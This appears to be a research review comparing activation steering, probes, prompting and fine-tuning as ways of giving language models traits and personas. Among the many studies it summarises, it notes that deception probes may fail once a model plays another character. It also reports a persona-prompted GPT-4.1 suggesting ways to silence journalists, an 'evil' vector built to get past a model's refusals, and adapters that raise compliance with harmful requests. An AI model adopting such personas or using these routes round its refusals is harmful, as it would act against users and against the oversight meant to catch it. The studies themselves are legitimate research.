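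Steering's failure to move Gemma's bets isn't strong evidence that the bets don't depend on whether an outcome is final, because a second test suggests that the steering may have been too weak. Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma directly whether each outcome was realized or on paper, and steering barely changed its answers. It answered "realized" 14% of the time without steering, 20% when they steered it towards "settled" and 12% when they steered it the other way. Its accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. (This test used a slightly different version of the direction, and some prompts contained the instruction twice.)

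Walsh and Barkett argue that a weak push can't explain their result, because even a weak push should have opposite effects when reversed. But if the push is too weak to matter, only noise remains, and noise needn't change sign when the push is reversed. They added the direction at one layer and only at the final token position, and acknowledge that other layers or positions might work better. Their result is good evidence that a direction can pass a held-out reading test without giving researchers control, but weaker evidence about what Gemma uses.

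### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Even when a concept can be steered, the direction that detects it best may not be the one that changes it best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of directions between a probe and a difference of means, the type of vector that persona vectors and P both are. Let m be the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts, such as true and false answers, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary within each group. The range is:

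w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ m, rescaled to length 1

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is very large, w points along m. When λ is small, w gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons, which makes w a better detector.

Suppose the activations are two independent, normally distributed numbers, and true answers average 2 higher than false ones on both, so m = (2, 2). The first number has a variance of 9 within each group and the second a variance of 1. The best probe divides each entry of m by its variance, which gives (2/9, 2), so it relies almost entirely on the second number. This probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one 93% of the time, compared with 81% for m. But if later layers use only the first number, adding the probe's direction will hardly affect them.

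Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. A direction could look effective only because it disturbs the model more, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for m. The directions that worked best for steering were much closer to m.

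For truthfulness, the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as m did. For sentiment, the probe steered about as well as m. A direction partway between the two steered sentiment even better, by 27% to 56%, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text to find the directions and to steer.

They then repeated the comparison at ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the directions that steered best lay either at the same point as those that probed best or further towards m. This count includes ties, so it shows a consistent order rather than a large gap in every case.

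This supports using the difference of means as a steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte got much stronger steering from a vector trained to imitate a prompt, but that doesn't conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's result, because Sadeghi and Becker searched only between a probe and m. Sadeghi and Becker also took their directions from labelled texts, not system prompts. Still, even if a probe trained on insecure prompts also detects an insecure adapter, adding the probe's direction may not make a model insecure.

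### Adding a training shift to an untrained model

Researchers can also measure the shift that training causes and add it to the original model. If the behaviour appears without any change to the weights, the shift is enough to cause it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with beliefs about the self, such as being incapable or unlovable, in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*.

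They started from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, in which one core belief shapes a person's immediate reactions, coping habits, memories and explanations of events. They trained ten models on immediate reactions only, using about 343 short replies to everyday situations for each of six beliefs (three negative ones and their opposites). They then tested the models on an inventory of situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The reply with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. In five areas that the training hadn't covered, such as coping and memory, the trained models chose the reply for their belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

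In three of these models, Wu and colleagues measured the average difference between the trained and untrained activations on the 12 inventory items about immediate reactions. They added this direction to the untrained model at one of three layers and one of three strengths, and tested it on the other areas. The table compares the best of the nine settings with the full effect of training from the same random seed:

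| Model | Largest shift from adding the direction | Shift from training | Share of training's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.9 points | 23.3 points | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.8 points | 19.4 points | 30% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.5 points | 17.8 points | 42% |

The direction moved choices towards the right belief, and favoured that belief over others of the same tone, in seven of the nine settings in Llama and five of nine in each of the other models. The effect therefore didn't depend on a single setting, although picking the best of the nine afterwards overstates its size. The direction also transferred from one area to others, which makes it less likely that it only captured the wording of the 12 items.

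A single vector may have done this well because much of what the models learned was the same in every situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply got after the neutral request "Say something.", the effect of training in Llama fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Most of the effect therefore came from making certain replies more likely whatever the situation, which a constant vector can imitate. A trait that appears only under criticism might be much harder to reproduce with one vector.

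The researchers also described the beliefs in prompts, and the best prompt for each model shifted its choices by 6.7 to 21.4 points. However, this shift may have a different cause from the shift after training. The researchers estimated how strongly the models favoured the intended belief, then adjusted for how close each reply was in meaning to the text that had conveyed it. With this adjustment, the preference remained when the belief came from training, but fell from 0.28 to 0.02 when it came from a description in the prompt. This fits the sceptical view that prompted models mostly prefer replies that resemble the prompt. The steering test used only the direction from training, so it can't show whether the prompts act along that direction.

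Choosing replies in an inventory is also a narrow kind of behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that persona prompts clearly changed how models described their own personalities but didn't consistently change their sycophancy or risk-taking, the only two behaviours tested.

Wu and colleagues found that training also affected behaviour on other tasks, for example by increasing "I don't know" answers, but they tested the added direction only with the inventory.

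### A preference for owls and a decoy

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, compared directions found with prompts to a direction produced by training for the same trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers alone. The new model picked up some of the preference, an effect called subliminal learning. They repeated the process for ten generations, in three separate chains. When asked to choose an animal, the tenth-generation models mentioned owls in 21% of replies, compared with none of 300 replies from the original model.

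The direction from training was the average activation of the three owl-trained models minus that of the original model. The directions from prompts needed only the original model. One was its average activation on prompts about owls minus that on factual prompts. Another was this owl direction minus a dolphin direction built the same way.

Vo and colleagues also built a decoy using the same steps as for the owl–dolphin direction, but subtracting one dolphin direction from another made with different dolphin prompts. This cancelled out the animal and left only accidental differences between the two sets of prompts. If the owl–dolphin direction detects a preference for owls, the owl models should score much higher on it than on the decoy.

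The tenth-generation models had moved 11.8 to 14.3 units along the owl–dolphin direction, but they had also moved 11.7 to 12.2 units along the decoy. Without the decoy, a researcher could easily have taken the first result as evidence of a hidden preference for owls.

The directions differed in how well they steered the original model. With a push almost as large as the activations, the direction from training made the model mention owls in 98% of replies at the best layer. The owl–dolphin direction reached 100%, and the decoy never exceeded 1.3%. The simpler owl direction reached 94% with a weaker push, but a stronger one often produced text too broken to count. The direction from training damaged the text least, but these results show that a direction from prompts can produce a trained behaviour as often.

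Owls are an easy case because the researchers counted mentions of a word. A direction made from prompts about owls may only make the word "owl" more likely, and insecurity has no such keyword. Steering with the training direction worked only from layer 21 onwards, although the owl models scored positively along it at all 28 layers. Researchers who choose a layer because a probe works there may therefore miss the layers where steering works.

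### Labels from the reply instead of the prompt

A readout trained to tell prompts apart may learn to recognise an instruction even when the model didn't follow it. Che and Wu (2026) avoided this in *Constitutional Value Potentials* by labelling each example with the value that the reply preserved.

In one example, a user asks how to knock down a wasp nest. The system prompt tells the model either to put safety first or to give the fully useful answer despite some risk. The model answers several times, and a second model, Kimi K2.6, scores each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved safety and, separately, helpfulness. Each reply's label is the difference between its two scores, so a reply that gives risky help counts as favouring helpfulness even if the model was told to put safety first.

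Che and Wu also subtracted the average activation for each version of the instruction. This removes the constant effect of that version, so a readout can't succeed just by telling the two versions apart.

They then tested whether conflicts between different values have a common structure. In the simplest version, every value has a position on one shared axis, and the difference between two positions gives the direction for that conflict. Suppose privacy is at 0.3, honesty at 0.2 and helpfulness at −0.3. The researchers could learn these positions from conflicts with helpfulness, then predict how the model resolves conflicts between honesty and privacy without labelling any of them. But honesty and privacy are only 0.1 apart, so a small error in either position could swap their order and reverse every prediction for that pair.

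Across five models, these readouts ranked replies correctly 69% to 81% of the time on pairs of values whose labels the researchers had withheld. They did best on conflicts with helpfulness or autonomy. With only ten training pairs, the sign for honesty and privacy was wrong in 88% of resamples for Qwen2.5-14B. The shared axis may therefore represent a broad choice between protecting and obliging people better than ten separate values.

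When the researchers also used labels from the pair they wanted to predict, readouts of the activations just before the reply predicted violations with a score of 0.79 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt scored 0.68 to 0.70. On requests with no instruction about priorities, the readouts still scored 0.73 to 0.79, while the word classifier fell to 0.47 to 0.54. This is fairly good evidence that the readouts detect more than the instruction's text, although a classifier based on word counts is a weak baseline.

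Che and Wu also steered Qwen2.5-7B along the directions they had predicted from other pairs. Pushing one way and then the other changed the balance between the two values by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. The average change was 59.0 points for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions. However, some random directions had large effects, so their average is low partly because positive and negative effects cancelled out.

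Che and Wu labelled replies instead of prompts, which may explain why they succeeded where Walsh and Barkett failed, but they also intervened at every token, used a larger model and measured a different behaviour. To test the effect of labelling alone, researchers could use the same replies to build one direction from reply labels and another from prompt labels, then steer with each in the same way.

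### Different prompts, different vectors

Directions can also depend on how researchers write the prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B from multiple-choice questions. They used seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself.

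Vectors from all seven prompt types moved the model towards the intended behaviour on average, and no type was clearly best. But vectors for the same behaviour, built from the same questions with different prompt types, had cosine similarities with each other ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Chance variation can't explain these differences, because redrawing a few hundred questions for one prompt type gave vectors with cosine similarities above 0.99.

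Two nearly perpendicular vectors can both control a behaviour if they share a small component that affects it. Suppose the behaviour depends only on the first of three numbers, and two prompts give the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their cosine is 0.1, but adding either one raises the first number by 1. The other numbers might represent the layout of the prompt or some other aspect of the behaviour.

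These cosines show that two prompts for the same behaviour can produce directions that differ more than P and A do in the persona-curvature result, where their cosine is 0.60. That cosine alone therefore isn't enough to conclude that prompts and training work differently. The comparison is rough, since Braun and colleagues studied an older model and measured activations at a single token.

Steering also made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, which the average effects don't show. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the shifts for individual questions pointed in similar directions, as one would expect when a single vector has to represent all of them.

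*PERSONA* (2026) similarly reports that steering vectors for Llama 3 8B kept working well when small open models, rather than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the contrasting instructions. Given Braun's results, good steering scores don't imply that the vectors were the same.

### Other characters, other vectors and other models

Researchers usually measure a trait's direction while the model is playing its ordinary assistant character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, measured the same traits under prompts that gave the model other personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness changed substantially with the persona, in ways that were consistent across traits. Where the directions differed more, steering and probes also behaved differently.

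This could matter a lot for monitoring. A deception probe built on the ordinary assistant may work less well once a user has prompted the model to play another character, which is when researchers would most want it to work. The same problem complicates the comparison between P and A, because an insecure adapter may have changed the character from which the model represents other traits.

Adding a second vector can also interfere with the first. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi steered Qwen3-8B with every pair of 19 general traits, such as humorous and sarcastic. Both traits came through in 64 of the 171 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, both traits scored more than 20 points below their levels when steered alone. All 40 failures involved two traits that the model doesn't normally show. The researchers added both vectors at full strength,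 so the size of the combined vector may have caused some of the failures.

Directions seem to transfer between models better as probes than as steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between two models' activations on neutral text and used it to transfer directions from one to the other. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the loss may come from the map, which fitted the test material less well than neutral text.

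### When a prompt fails to bring out a trait

If a prompt makes a model behave insecurely, the original weights can produce that behaviour. The model may still have the trait when a prompt fails, because the wording may be poor, the model may refuse to comply, or it may already show the trait so strongly that the prompt adds little.

Zeng and colleagues' audit of 53 traits contains examples of both refusal and saturation. Nine of the traits concerned work as an agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, already scored at least 70 out of 100 on all nine without steering. Steering raised their scores by only 2 to 4 points on average because the traits were already present.

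gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples that the researchers needed to build a vector for "evil", so they built one from a fine-tuned version that didn't refuse and added it to the original model. The average score for evil in the original model's replies then reached as high as 62 out of 100. Scores varied widely, and some replies still ended in refusal after the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading towards harmful content.

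So the failed prompt was poor evidence that the original model couldn't behave this way. But the successful vector doesn't prove that the model already had a direction for evil, since the vector came from a model with different weights and may have added something new. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* also included no random vectors for comparison, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own replies.

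The owl experiment is a clearer case because the researchers knew how the models had acquired the trait. The tenth-generation models mentioned owls in 21% of replies with the default system prompt in place, but in none of 180 replies when Vo and colleagues removed it. Anyone who tested the models only without the prompt would have concluded that the preference was gone.

The preference also left a trace in the activations that could be used to steer the original model. Vo and colleagues measured how each tenth-generation model's activations differed from the original's under the default prompt, then added that difference to the original's activations with no system prompt. The original then mentioned owls in 19% of replies. It never mentioned them when the difference came from a control model that had gone through number training without any owl preference.

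A low cosine between P and A is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers check that the prompt brought out the trait. If it didn't, they may have compared the effect of training with that of an instruction the model didn't follow. Trying several prompts, with and without the default system prompt, would reduce this risk, but even if every prompt failed, that wouldn't prove the trait is absent.

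## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on what the model does

A model prompted to show a trait and one fine-tuned to show it may give similar replies to ordinary questions but behave differently when a user tells them to stop, when the conversation gets long, or when a question has little to do with the trait. Researchers can test for these differences without looking at activations.

Two models that behave alike on ordinary questions may also differ in how strong a trait is. Suppose a prompted model gives an insecure reply 99% of the time and a trained one 99.99% of the time, a difference few tests would detect. If a contrary instruction divides the odds of an insecure reply by 1,000 in both models, the prompted model's odds fall from 99 to about 0.1 and the trained model's from 9,999 to about 10. The prompted model then gives an insecure reply 9% of the time and the trained one 91%. Training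 would appear to make the trait far more robust, although a stronger prompt might have done the same.

### Fifty behaviours

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025) studied 50 behaviours, from writing in capitals to impersonating Marie Curie. The first version of the paper, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, lists prompting, steering and fine-tuning as its three methods but reports results only for prompting and steering.

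The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding a difference-of-means vector at layer 15. They prompted the same model with one short template, "You are" followed by a description and the question. They also prompted GPT-4.1, but a gap between steered Llama and prompted GPT-4.1 could come from the model instead of the method. These are the average trait scores, out of 100, with Llama on both sides:

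| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed for an identity. This is plausible, since when a prompt names Marie Curie, every later token can attend to her name. But they steered only one layer, and another layer might have worked better for public figures.

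Steering also damaged the replies more than prompting did. Steered replies averaged 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted ones. Those averages cover all trials, which may include steering strengths well above the best one. On the other hand, the researchers searched for good steering strengths but used only one prompt template, so the prompts may not have been the best possible either.

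The ranking of two methods can therefore depend on the behaviour tested, so the result of comparing prompting with fine-tuning on insecurity alone might not hold for a persona that requires knowledge.

### A constitution as a prompt and as training data

Maiya and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning, using the same constitutions for both. For each persona, the first stage of training used about 6 million tokens of paired replies. The second used 10,000 reflections written by the model being trained, such as a letter to an earlier version of itself, and 2,000 of its conversations with itself. The prompted baseline was the original model with the constitution in its system prompt, plus a few sentences stating that these traits shaped its goals and that it shouldn't disclose them.

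To test whether each persona persisted under pressure, the researchers added one of eight contrary instructions to each of 500 new questions. One was "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They then used a classifier to predict which of the 11 personas had produced each reply. Prompted models often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steered versions of Llama and Gemma kept their personas much better, but steered Qwen did poorly. The fine-tuned models had the highest average scores.

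However, the contrary instructions are not an equivalent test for a prompted model and a trained one. The prompted model has two conflicting instructions and may reasonably follow the later one. The trained model has no persona instruction to drop, and "Only respond in a way that feels most like you" could even lead it to express its trained character. Other instructions ask for a neutral style. If a model stays sarcastic after a user asks for neutrality, its character is robust, but it is also worse at following instructions. Maiya and colleagues averaged the results over all eight instructions, which hides the difference between these kinds of instruction.

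They also measured coherence by having a judge choose the more coherent of two replies. In a second robustness test, the original model wrote the first reply of a conversation in its usual style, and the fine-tuned model then had to answer "Tell me more". This test is scored with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines how many of a persona's replies the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that persona.

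| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained model judged more coherent than prompted | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Fully trained model judged more coherent than steered | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| F1 on "Tell me more", first training stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 on "Tell me more", both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage of training clearly helped models recover their character after an out-of-character reply. But the test included no prompted models, so it can't show that training does better than prompting.

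The coherence results do compare prompting with fine-tuning, and they depend heavily on the model. Prompted Gemma came close to its trained version, and Maiya and colleagues had the impression that it exaggerated its traits less than prompted Llama and Qwen did. A prompt asking for a subtler performance might have narrowed the gap for those two models. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the replies that the trained models had learned to imitate, so it may have favoured writing that resembled its own.

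#### Was the prompt as good as the training?

Maiya and colleagues put less work into the prompted baseline than into the trained models. They tuned the constitutions for training by revising them after testing early trained models. For the prompts, they put the same text in a single template, also used for the teacher. The template has no instructions for what to do if a user asks the model to drop its character. The trained students also learned from a larger model's interpretation of each constitution, while the prompted models had only their own.

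The results therefore show that training a model of up to 8 billion parameters with this method made its character more robust than one untuned prompt did, but not how robust the best prompt would have made it.

#### Breadth and side effects

Maiya and colleagues tested how far training on a constitution of about ten statements changed the rest of a model's character. They gave a model two trait words, told it to adopt one without revealing which, and had a judge infer its choice from the reply. From 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, they ranked the traits by how often each model preferred them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution. Models also became less likely to choose traits opposed to their constitution, even though the constitutions focus on the desired traits. The researchers compared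 only models before and after training, so the test doesn't show whether a prompt could have equally broad effects.

They also ran five standard benchmarks for three of the personas. Llama's score on MMLU fell from 67.4% to 65.3% for the loving persona and to 64.1% for the "flourishing" persona, which puts humanity's interests first. It fell to 53.9% for the "misaligned" persona, whose constitution asks for misleading answers.

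Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training doesn't otherwise degrade capability, but some of its side effects on Qwen were large. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and 47.9% with the flourishing persona. Both drops are about four standard errors. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by more than 10 points with the same personas. Without benchmark scores for the prompted models, we can't tell whether prompting would have had fewer side effects.

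### How deeply a model adopts a persona

Personascope (June 2026) seems to contradict the finding that prompted personas are brittle. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a Voldemort persona in several ways and measured how fully it took on the character. A short system prompt was the most effective method.

Their first measure, persona-adoption depth, runs from 0 to 1 and has five components: how often the model identifies as the persona, how rarely it says it is an AI, how rarely it admits to playing a part, whether it keeps the identity under pressure, and whether it puts the persona before the default assistant. Their second measure, value drift, measures how far the model moves towards harmful or misaligned behaviour, based mostly on its refusals and its answers to moral questions.

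"Depth" here means that a model keeps claiming an identity when someone challenges it. A model that reliably obeys an instruction to stay in character would score highly, so a high score may reflect only compliance.

| How GPT-4.1 acquired the Voldemort persona | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, persona tied to a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
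| System prompt: "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt that also asks for his voice and for answers in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The last two rows show how much the prompt's wording matters. When the prompt contained only the name, the model's values drifted less than half as far as they did after ordinary fine-tuning. When it also asked the model to stay in character, they drifted further than after fine-tuning. Because a few extra words reversed which method caused more value drift, the ranking can't reflect a fixed difference between prompts and weights.

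The training data may also have put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Berczi and colleagues describe the data for the tagged version as benign facts. If the ordinary version learned from similar facts, its training included no examples of answering hostile questions as Voldemort would or of staying in character under pressure. Such examples might have raised its scores considerably.

A reader of the Personascope post doubted the result because of Maiya's findings, and asked whether larger models might follow system prompts better. Size could be part of the explanation, since Maiya's largest model had 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96 with a system prompt. But how readily a model takes on the role matters too, since Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35, and refusals don't explain its low score.

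Another explanation is that each project favored a different method. Maiya and colleagues compared an elaborate training method with an untuned prompt. Berczi and colleagues compared an explicit instruction to stay in character with fine-tuning that may not have taught the model to do so. In each case, the method with the more direct instruction or training did better. Personascope's comparison with fine-tuning also covers only GPT-4.1 and two personas, Voldemort and Stalin, and its error estimates don't include variation between training runs.

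#### Identity without the values

The identity a model claims can be a poor guide to how it will act. All the versions of GPT-4.1 introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt refused, while the ordinary fine-tuned version suggested finding compromising information to use against them. In GPT-4o, a short "seed" prompt produced another persona that reached a depth of 0.81 but refused all 40 harmful requests.

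The value drift measure mostly counts harmful changes, so a persona can score low on it and still change the model's behaviour. A Marie Curie persona scored near zero, but could still have changed how the model explains science or which subjects it brings up.

The wording of the questions can also affect the result. When Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones, the rate at which the Voldemort persona gave in-character excuses for its modern knowledge fell from 0.94 to 0.55, so a comparison needs to use the same open questions for every method.

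### Long conversations

The formula for one attention layer suggests that a prompt's effect could fade as a conversation gets longer. The prompt gets half the attention if its tokens have the same total exp(s) as the other tokens, but its share falls to 5% if the other tokens' total then grows 19-fold. An adapter, by contrast, changes how the model processes every token.

Other effects can offset this. The model can learn to attend strongly to its system prompt, and its own insecure replies make later ones more likely, so a prompted trait might even grow stronger.

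*Persona Cartography* (2026) trained adapters to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits. In one test, the researchers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's openness with either a system prompt or an adapter and tracked it through 15-turn conversations. Openness drifted back to its original level with the prompt but stayed low with the adapter. The researchers hadn't matched the two interventions for strength, and they ran only two sets of ten conversations for each. A developer could also repeat the instructions every few turns, which would be a fairer comparison with an adapter that acts on every token.

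Personascope includes an example in which a prompted persona may instead have grown stronger during the conversation. The system-prompted Voldemort refused a request about dangerous chemicals on the third turn, but by the ninth turn it was giving advice on suppressing the press. The two requests were different, though, so the example doesn't prove that the persona strengthened.

### Scaling, reversing and combining traits

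An adapter has a practical advantage over a paragraph of instructions in that it consists of numbers, so researchers can do arithmetic with it. If ΔW₁ is the weight change for one trait and ΔW₂ the change for another, they can run the model with:

W + a₁ΔW₁ + a₂ΔW₂

Setting a₁ to 1 gives the trait at its trained strength, 0.5 applies half the weight change and −1 reverses that change. Across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, *Persona Cartography* found that a trait mostly rose steadily with the scale of its adapter, and that the effects of several adapters roughly added up. Gemma 3 27B expresses frustration when it can't solve a problem, and a reversed neuroticism adapter reduced this about as well as an adapter trained to lower neuroticism.

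Text has no exact equivalent, because no operation can rewrite a paragraph describing insecurity so that it has half the effect. A developer can ask a model to be "slightly anxious" or "extremely anxious", but has to find out by trial how much each phrase changes the behaviour. But this kind of control doesn't strictly require training, because researchers can also scale, reverse and add the activation shifts that prompts cause, then use the result to steer the model.

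Adapter arithmetic has limits. When the researchers combined five adapters in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's MMLU score became much more likely to drop once the adapters' scales added up to more than about 2. The adapters also changed traits they weren't meant to change. Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests on one benchmark, although one might expect a less agreeable person to refuse more often.

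A control adapter showed that some of these effects come from the training method. The researchers trained it on a constitution that asked for no change in any Big Five trait. It still changed how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly corrected the model, almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did.

The persona-curvature project repeated the scaling test with its own Qwen3.5-4B adapters and reported the results on its site, *Personality in weight space*. Unlike *Persona Cartography*, it found that the behavioural effects of mixtures weren't additive, so additivity may depend on the model, the traits or how they are measured.

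The site also gives a reason to distrust personality questionnaires. Before any training, Qwen3.5-4B gave an average rating of 4.64 out of 5 to statements that describe having a trait. On reverse-worded statements, where agreement indicates the opposite, a consistent model would give about 1.4, but Qwen gave 2.88, so it tends to agree with statements regardless of their content. A prompt or adapter that made it more likely to agree with statements in general would appear to change several traits at once.

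### Learning facts from context and from training

A model may also generalise differently from a text in its prompt than from the same text in its training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), using facts that Gemini 1.5 Flash couldn't have seen before, such as descriptions of invented celebrities. They either fine-tuned the model on the facts or put them in its prompt, then asked about things that followed from the facts.

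One test used statements in which the celebrity's name came before the description, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model was then given a description and had to choose the matching name from four options. It was almost always right when the statements were in the prompt, but after fine-tuning on them it was almost always wrong, doing worse than chance. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names that had come at the end of other training sentences, whatever the description.

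The training objective helps explain this. Learning to continue a name with a description raises p(description | name). By Bayes' rule, this is related to the probability needed for the test:

p(name | description) = p(description | name) × p(name) / p(description)

A language model's predictions need not obey this equation, so training can raise the first term on the right without raising the term on the left. When the fact is in the prompt, the model can attend to the whole sentence and use it in either direction.

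Context had a smaller advantage in other tests, though it was still noticeable for comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". In a larger set of connected facts about invented categories, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. Neither method did well when the model was given only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest.

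Lampinen and colleagues also removed much of the difference by changing the training data. They gave a language model the facts in context, had it generate rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. With this extra data, fine-tuning did nearly perfectly on the celebrity test and often beat prompting on the connected facts. So the original gap, which appeared when both methods used identical data, wasn't a limit on what fine-tuning can teach.

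Character training already uses something like this extra data, because the teacher's replies show what the constitution implies, so the student doesn't have to work it out. A student trained only on the constitution's sentences might do much worse. Even with the teacher's help, someone has to anticipate during training which situations will matter, whereas a prompted model can use the constitution when a new situation comes up. Lampinen and colleagues tested facts and procedures, not character, so it is still untested whether having the constitution in the prompt gives prompted characters an advantage in unfamiliar situations.

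### A fair comparison

A fair comparison between prompting and fine-tuning would start with the same model and the same description of the trait. Context distillation would keep what the model is given similar in both cases. If researchers want to fine-tune on replies from a stronger model, they could put some of those replies in the prompt as examples.

They would then match the strength of the trait on a set of development questions, which is easy to do by adjusting the adapter's scale. Suppose the best insecure prompt scores 80 out of 100, and the adapter scores 72 at a scale of 1 and 84 at a scale of 1.5. A scale of about 1.3 should bring the adapter close to 80. The target should be well below the top of the range, because two models that both score 99 could differ greatly in strength, as in the example with odds.

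A fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning allows the same amount of tuning for each. If scores vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 20 attempts will score about 9 points above the average. Comparing the best of 20 training runs with a single prompt would therefore favour fine-tuning even if the two methods were equally good. Some of the 9 points will be luck, so the final comparison should use questions that were not used to choose the best attempt. It should also include several training runs and several paraphrases of the prompt, because a single run or prompt may be unusual.

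Researchers should give prompted and fine-tuned models the same tests. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests prompting, fine-tuning and internal interventions on the same two kinds of task. When the model plays a character, researchers should score its responses to requests for a neutral style separately from its responses to attempts to expose a "real" identity, and use a judge that didn't write the training data. In long conversations, they should test the prompt with and without reminders.

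Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that an intervention should preserve: fluency and unrelated abilities, properties closely related to the target, and those related properties on unfamiliar kinds of input. To check for such side effects, an insecure model could be tested on mathematics, on whether it still expresses confidence when it has good evidence, and on whether it still does so in technical or foreign-language conversations. Running the same tests with a neutral prompt and a neutral adapter would show how much of any damage comes from the method itself.

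No study described here meets all these conditions, but some differences can already be attributed to the choice between prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting has an advantage when the model has to draw a new conclusion from a fact, because the fact is in text the model can refer to. Later text can weaken a prompt's effect, while an adapter's weights apply throughout, so a trained trait is probably harder for a user to override. Only the weight change can be scaled directly by a number.

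The evidence on depth and coherence is much less useful for comparing prompting with fine-tuning, because the prompts and the training differed in effort and content. The apparent advantage of adapters in long conversations is plausible, but it comes from comparing interventions of different strengths. To compare side effects, researchers would first have to test prompted models on the same benchmarks as fine-tuned ones.
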